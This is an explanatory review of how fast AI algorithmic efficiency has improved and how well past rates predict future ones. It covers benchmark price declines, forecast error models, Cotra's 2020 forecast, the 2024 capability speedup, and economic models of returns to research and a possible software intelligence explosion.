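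How recently a model first reached each score probably explains more of the range. A seven-month series covers only the period just after a model first reaches a score, when prices fall fastest. Cottier and colleagues noted that the steepest falls had all occurred in the most recent year and might not last. *The Price of Progress* found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

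Gundlach and colleagues say their overall rates are lower because they counted the tokens each model used, left out the market's first years, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. In February 2026 Epoch AI itself described the 2025 study as less than ideal evidence, because it didn't account for reasoning models and was probably unusually prone to distortion by models trained to do well on benchmarks. By then, Epoch roughly estimated that the price of a given score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. It also warned that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of equally reliable work may be falling more slowly than the price of an equal score.

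## How well past rates have predicted later ones

People usually quote a rate of efficiency gain to predict what will happen next. They may want to know whether the average rate will hold, whether a forecast published today will turn out right, or what the next advance will be and when it will arrive.

The average rate of progress can be stable even when individual advances are unpredictable, provided they are small and frequent. Suppose efficiency in two fields rises about threefold a year on average, with improvements arriving at random. In the first field, about 100 improvements a year each raise efficiency by 1.1 per cent. Their number typically varies by about 10 from year to year, so the yearly gain is between 2.7-fold and 3.3-fold in about two years out of three. In the second, progress comes from breakthroughs that each triple efficiency and arrive once a year on average. That field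 makes no progress in 37 per cent of years and at least ninefold progress in 26 per cent. Breakthroughs this large don't average out over a few years, so even a forecaster who knew the long-run rate exactly would often be badly wrong.

Algorithms have improved smoothly in some cases and in large jumps in others. Grace found mostly smooth progress in six domains. But two changes account for most of the reconstructed gain in language models, and the 1998 version of CPLEX solved mixed-integer programs more than ten times as fast as the previous version.

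### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how accurate simple forecasts would have been for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. None of the 53 was an algorithm. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

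Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. With an ordinary trend line, costs return to the line after an unusually good year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the next year's progress starts from the new level.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they took the latest cost and added $\tau$ times the average yearly change over the previous $m$ years. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate or because the estimated average was wrong to begin with. If $K$ is known, the expected squared error is

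$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from misjudging the average. The table gives the square root of this error as a multiple of $K$.

| Years ahead | With 5 past yearly changes | With 16 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

A longer history reduces the error of a 20-year forecast by a third. It hardly improves a one-year forecast, because most of the error there comes from next year's shock.

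Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by taking each past year in turn and forecasting costs for every later year in the series, using only six years of data each time. This gave 8,212 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had much less data there.

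The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster working when the data began would not have known which ones to drop.

Knowing how much of a technology people had produced didn't improve forecasts much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

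### No long series for algorithms

To apply this model to algorithms, researchers would need yearly measurements of the same efficiency gain, on fixed hardware, for well over a decade. Farmer and Lafond considered their own series short, though those often had 15 or 20 points. The ImageNet series has six record-holders in seven years and stops in 2019. Bixby's solver tests cover eleven steps between versions, but the set of problems changed between some of them. Chess ratings go back four decades but combine the effects of hardware and software. The statistical study of language models assumed a constant rate, so it produced one rate instead of a series.

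The 53 technologies still give some idea of how large the errors might be. Those that improved faster were also less steady, with $K$ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. A threefold yearly gain is a rate of 1.10, which implies a $K$ of about 0.86. A three-year forecast based on five past yearly changes would then be a 27-fold gain, with a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between about 4 and 180. This estimate extrapolates beyond the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, which improved about 2.3-fold a year. It also leaves out the carry-over between years, and including that would widen the range.

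That range depends on accurate measurements of five yearly gains. For language models, even the past average is uncertain. Epoch AI's review gives the 2024 statistical estimate as 3-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. The table shows how long 1,000 H100 chips running at full speed would take to match a run of that size using methods from three years later.

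| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 11 months |
| 3 | 27 | 6 weeks |
| 64 | about 262,000 | 6 minutes |

The highest annual rate is 43 times the lowest, but compounded over three years they give totals that differ by a factor of nearly 78,000. A rate of 64 would give six minutes, which is absurd, so that rate can't last. A rate of 10 would give 28 hours, which is much harder to rule out.

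### Cotra's forecast from 2020

Few published forecasts of algorithmic progress are old enough to check. The best known is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used estimates of the computation done by brains and evolution to predict when developers could afford to train AI capable of transforming the world. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an efficiency gain of about 1.3-fold a year.

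Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasoning for her choice of halving time. She started with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for image classifiers, about 13 months for optimisation solvers, and a colleague's reading of Grace's survey, which gave 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time, arguing that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system that nobody has built yet, and that such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model.

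In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's forecast with Epoch AI's figures, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress contributed 3.0-fold a year in Epoch AI's figures and 1.3-fold in Cotra's, a difference that accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a log scale. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

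Cotra's adjustment explains only about 30 per cent of the error, measured on a log scale. Without it, the 16-month halving time would have predicted 1.7-fold progress a year instead of 1.3-fold, compared with a later estimate of 3.0-fold. The rest of the error comes from using image classifiers to predict language models. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the easy accuracy target in Hernandez and Brown's study, but nearly all of the tenfold variation between targets comes from one extreme case.

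Also, the figure of 3.0 is an estimate, not an observed outcome. Cotra's 1.3 is below the low end of the 2024 study's interval, so it was probably too low for frontier models. But it is close to the 1.35-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for a small, fixed compute budget. A forecaster could have been nearly right about the gain at a fixed scale and still have badly underestimated it for developers whose budgets were growing.

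In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra described her earlier projections for algorithms, hardware and spending as "simple trendline forecasts, which I didn't put very much thought into". She now wanted to model progress as a result of research investment, which would probably rise if AI products made money, and to account for AI systems automating some of the research. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent, although she gave more weight to other reasons, such as a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

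Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised the model for using a single fixed value for algorithmic efficiency. A range of rates would have made the forecast less precise but less misleading, since the original model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

### Scores attainable with a given budget

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran a more systematic test over a much shorter period. They used scores from about 5,000 models on public leaderboards and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of models should fall on or below:

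$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta \log_{10} C)}}$$

$C$ is the compute used in the main training run, and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve shows roughly the best score developers can get from a given $C$ after any further training. Using the single best model instead would have made the curve depend on outliers.

Researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next quarter, repeating this three times up to March 2025. They measured the coverage error, which is the share of new models on or below the old curve minus the intended 98 per cent.

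| Benchmark | Skill tested | Attainable score at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Did the curve hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Yes |
| MUSR | Reasoning about stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some drift |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics | 54% | No, scores kept rising |

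On the four stable benchmarks, the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points. This is less precise than it sounds, because the curve is meant to lie above 98 per cent of new models. The error therefore can't exceed +2 points, and an error of −2 points means that twice as many models beat the curve as intended, 4 per cent rather than 2. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve and only 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

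If a curve really doesn't move, the best developers are getting no more out of the same compute on that benchmark, so efficiency hasn't improved there. One quarter is too short to establish this, because even if efficiency triples every year, it rises only 1.3-fold in three months, which is a small shift on a graph that covers several orders of magnitude of compute.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer, more informative check on 2,400 open-weight models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and were missing from the leaderboard. The best of these models still scored below the old curves, with the main exceptions in mathematics. This suggests slow progress at fixed compute on knowledge tests, which fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that shared progress on MMLU-Pro had stopped by about the middle of their study.

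For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15 to 52 per cent between the earliest and latest dates in the data. But the score can rise at a fixed model size without any gain in efficiency, because developers have been training small models on more and more text, and training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes ten times the compute.

The curves moved on the benchmarks where further training helps most. After the main training run, models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Some of the apparent progress in mathematics may come from the compute used for further training, which $C$ leaves out. The mathematics curve also rose mainly for models trained with large amounts of compute, which is consistent with the new methods working best at scale.

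### The faster rise from 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined lines to 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fit best when they join at 8 April 2024, where the slope increases from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1.

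Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show exactly how progress sped up. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

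A forecast that missed this change would have been far too low within two years. Extending Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month.

Epoch AI's newer line, fitted to record-setting reasoning models up to that June, predicted a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. This is a small test, and the comparison is approximate because Epoch AI changed its statistical method at about that time. By mid-August, no model had beaten the June record, although the line had risen by 2.5 points.

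The timing of the change is puzzling. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* examines a different measure, the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. On that measure, the faster trend began in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September, and several models without reasoning training lie on it. Part of the explanation may be that the fitted lines have to join. On the capabilities index, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the line for other models and, if extended backwards, crosses it in about February 2024. Fitting joined lines could therefore make a sudden jump in September look like a change of slope seven months earlier.

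### Better methods or new spending?

Capability can rise faster without efficiency rising faster. The International AI Safety Report puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. If capability rises with compute as Ho and colleagues estimated, that growth adds roughly 6 or 7 points a year to the index. This roughly equals the yearly rise before reasoning models and is about half of the 14 points a year since. If better methods supplied all the rest, their contribution would have grown from almost nothing to an efficiency gain of about 4- to 8-fold a year. The conversion from compute to index points is rough because it relies on only 12 Llama models.

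The other possibility is that developers found a new way to use compute. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Suppose a company uses 1 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its main training run, then increases compute for reinforcement learning 20-fold a year and compute for the main run 4-fold. The two are equal after just under three years, and from then on compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the total. Capability could rise unusually fast during those three years even if nobody improved the method after the first year.

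For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute. The November record shows no sign of a slowdown yet. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises an earlier forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to noticeably faster progress, partly because AI systems have become more useful in AI research.

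The speedup in 2024 probably came from a new method whose benefits then grew with spending. Public data can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the spending. Epoch AI points out that developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more compute for each answer and trained models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months. A forecaster who treats the faster rate as permanent assumes either that this spending can keep growing as fast or that another such method will arrive by the time its growth slows.

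### Rates in current forecasts

Many recent forecasts assume that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies that rate by 1.5 for cheaper hardware and 2.5 for larger investment, then rounds the result from 11.25 down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. Tadepalli uses 3.22, the factor by which *The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithms cut prices on GPQA Diamond each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and Ho guessed 10 in Epoch AI's review.

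| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 2–6 | 8–216 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 3 | 27 |
| Tadepalli | 3.22 | 33 |
| *The Closing Window* | 3–60 | 27–216,000 |
| Ho's guess | 10 (2–50) | 1,000 (8–125,000) |

To keep a legal compute threshold covering models of the same capability, a government would have to lower it 27-fold over three years if efficiency improved at the lowest rate in the range given in *The Closing Window*, and 216,000-fold at the highest.

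The agreement around 3 is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of these figures come from the same 2024 statistical study. The range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* closely matches the interval in that study's preprint, but the interval in the final abstract is much wider. According to the report, training compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if its trend continued. Over the same five years, efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year would compound to a factor of between 32 and about 7,800, so effective compute would grow by a factor of roughly 100,000 to 24 million.

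## What sets the pace of improvement: research effort and computing power

Anyone who extends a past rate of progress assumes that its causes will continue. The rates for language models come from years when companies were hiring quickly, buying more chips for experiments and training ever larger models. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each year staff numbers at leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold, the world's AI computing capacity 3.3-fold, and the compute used in training runs 4- to 5-fold. If one of these stops growing, the effect on efficiency gains depends on how much of the past gains it caused.

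### Returns to research

Economists often describe innovation with a formula from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is efficiency, $I$ is research input (such as the number of researchers), and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

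The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, $r$ equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input, and each doubling of research input multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. Suppose that each year efficiency triples and the number of researchers grows 2.4-fold. Then $r = \ln 3/\ln 2.4$, or about 1.25. If growth in the number of researchers slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the yearly efficiency gain would eventually fall to about 1.7-fold. If the number of researchers stopped growing, efficiency would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

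A value of 1 has no special meaning while people do the research. It becomes a threshold if AI systems do all of it, because better methods then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better methods. Suppose research input rises in proportion to efficiency, $\lambda$ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months:

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if $r = 2$ | Time if $r = 0.5$ |
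|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

With $r = 2$, a 16-fold gain takes about two and a half years, and each doubling takes less time than the last. With $r = 0.5$, the same gain takes 15 years. Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because progress speeds up without added hardware.

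### Estimates from chess to language models

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates $r$ for several kinds of software, but not for language models. Tadepalli lists a later estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Estimate of $r$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
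| Image classification | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on the project's shared platform, which is closer to compute for experiments than to a count of researchers. Efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and testing grew 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the estimate in the table. However, efficiency did not grow steadily, and it jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions.

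Erdil and colleagues also used the chess data to test whether research input affects the pace of improvement at all. It apparently does ($p = 0.004$), although a formula that included research input predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than one without it. Some of the correlation could also arise because people run more tests when progress looks promising. For productivity in the US economy, they couldn't establish whether research input has an effect. The number of researchers and productivity had risen together so closely that 67 years of data gave only as much information for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$ as about three independent observations.

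For each of the other fields in their study, they had one average rate of progress and used the number of people publishing papers as the research input. The SAT figure is the weakest because they assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, like hardware, on the grounds that Fichte and colleagues had found algorithms at least as important as hardware. But that study counted solved problems, and those counts don't convert into an efficiency gain.

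The vision figure is calculated from the 9-month halving time alone, although that estimate has an interval of 4 to 25 months. Dividing growth rates gives an $r$ of 1.45 at 9 months, but about 3.3 at 4 months and 0.5 at 25. The value of $r$ also depends on how research input is measured. In a young field, counting only the people who work directly on a problem produces a lower $r$, because their number usually grows much faster than the wider community whose ideas they use.

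### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. A shortage of compute may hardly slow progress if skilled researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. But if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and they estimated how much the companies changed their compute per employee in response. This gives the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and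 the scarcer one limits progress.

The answer depends on what counts as an experiment. When Whitfill and Wu used total research compute, they estimated a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and measured research compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could support. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

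These results imply very different conditions for an explosion with fixed compute:

| Researchers and compute are | Condition for progress to keep accelerating |
|---|---|
| Substitutes ($\sigma > 1$) | $r > 1$ |
| In between ($\sigma = 1$) | $r$ times the weight on labour must exceed 1 |
| Complements ($\sigma < 1$) | Ideas must get easier to find as methods improve |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that is the weight on labour, the middle case requires $r$ to exceed 3, well above the language-model estimate of 1.89. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last case fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers.

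Their data are too limited to show which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of $\sigma$ if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments for the whole decade, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Taken literally, the second version would mean that effective research input barely grew during a decade of rapid progress.

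A company could learn more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. That would be expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests surveying managers instead, asking how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### If compute stopped growing

Larger training runs are another possible cause of past gains. In the MIT retraining experiments, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, so companies got larger gains from the same design by training with more compute. This effect depends on training compute, whereas Whitfill and Wu studied the compute used for research.

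Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, while the number of researchers grew 2.4-fold and compute for experiments grew 3.3-fold. Now suppose all compute stops growing, but hiring continues at the same pace.

| Main cause of past gains | What happens to efficiency |
|---|---|
| More researchers | It keeps tripling every year |
| Researchers and experiments, with a third of the weight on researchers | The yearly gain falls towards 1.3-fold |
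| Experiments that researchers can't replace | Progress keeps slowing despite the hiring |
| Larger training runs that increase the gains from old ideas | Gains from this source stop at once |

For the second row, research input had been growing at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2.4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.3$, or 1.09, which makes $r$ about 1. Without growth in compute, that rate falls to 0.29, which is a growth factor of $e^{0.29}$, or about 1.3.

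All of these causes probably contributed. Staff, experiments and training runs grew together, so a forecaster can't use the past rate of improvement alone to separate their effects.

### Ho and Davidson on automated research

In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho argues that one error makes earlier estimates of $r$ for language models too low and another makes them too high. The estimates are based on a threefold efficiency gain per year, but Ho now thinks tenfold is closer. Since $\ln 10$ is 2.1 times $\ln 3$, this correction roughly doubles $r$ if the estimated growth in research input stays the same. However, the estimates also attribute gains from larger training runs to research, which makes $r$ too high.

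Ho is unsure of the net effect but leans towards thinking an explosion is less likely than it seemed before the review. One reason is that some important methods may be useless at small scale. For example, training on human feedback or long reasoning would plausibly not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. Ho still sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of something like a 100,000-fold software gain in a year. Automated researchers might find methods that work well at existing budgets, or improve the training data instead.

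Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees about the direction of the second correction but thinks it is small. Its size depends on how a company measures its progress. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. It can compare the finished models, or it can retrain the new method at the old budget:

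| | Finished models | New method at the old budget |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 method | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Compute the 2025 method would need to match it | $10^{26}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The first comparison includes the extra benefit the new method gets from a larger training run. That benefit wouldn't be available during an explosion on fixed hardware, so the second figure is the right one for estimating $r$.

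The logarithm of 2.5 is about three-quarters that of 3.3, so the correction would lower an $r$ of 1.89 to about 1.44, still well above 1. It would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.91, so this modest correction could determine whether $r$ exceeds 1.

Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows less between measurements, and each new measurement uses a more recent reference method. If methods improve evenly through the year, measuring every quarter would reduce the yearly overstatement in the example from a factor of 1.33 to about 1.07.

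This is a good argument about measurements inside companies, but Davidson is guessing how companies make them and asks them to publish the data. The argument doesn't apply to the public estimates, because the threefold rate comes from models released over more than a decade, during which training compute grew enormously. Growing budgets may also make new ideas worth trying at each larger scale, and frequent measurement can't remove that effect. With fixed compute, researchers might use up the good ideas for that scale.

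*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the problem in the formula capability = $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of methods and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing, however quickly automated researchers achieve it.

Fixed compute may limit progress less than history suggests, if researchers favoured large-scale methods only because their budgets were growing. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some university groups do now.

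### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models treat a more efficient AI system as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could equal one outstanding scientist. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

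An explosion in AI progress requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve quickly. Suppose research tasks have to be done in fixed proportions and AI can do 90 per cent of them. People can then concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent, so research can go at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, with less compute for each.

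Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency. Capability returns are 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns are 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion, and they did in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of an explosion.

The efficiency figure is the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 in logarithms, divided by 0.86 for growth in research staff. The 0.92 is a pooled estimate, and the sources behind it disagree badly:

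| Source of the efficiency rate | Yearly rate (log) | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed science score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Statistical study of language-model training | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Retraining experiments, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

An analyst's view of whether efficiency returns exceed 1 therefore depends largely on which measurement of efficiency they trust. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

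The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't resolve the disagreement between Ho and Davidson. Also, efficiency in the model refers to the efficiency of running AI researchers, which can improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

### Has AI already changed the pace?

AI has changed how companies do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure activity, and a company can write far more code without finding better methods any faster.

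The paper roughly calculates whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. It assumes $r = 1$ and estimates that each unit of growth in log efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold boost from AI after a rise of about 16 points. Since $4^{1/16}$ is 1.09, each point added about 9 per cent, less than the required 15. According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

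The 15 per cent threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of $r$ used to calculate it. If efficiency were improving tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research input had grown threefold, as the paper assumes, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent. The same 9 per cent would then exceed that threshold. However, surveys probably overstate the boost, and faster code-writing speeds up only part of the research.

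None of these figures measures the pace of algorithmic progress directly. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent.
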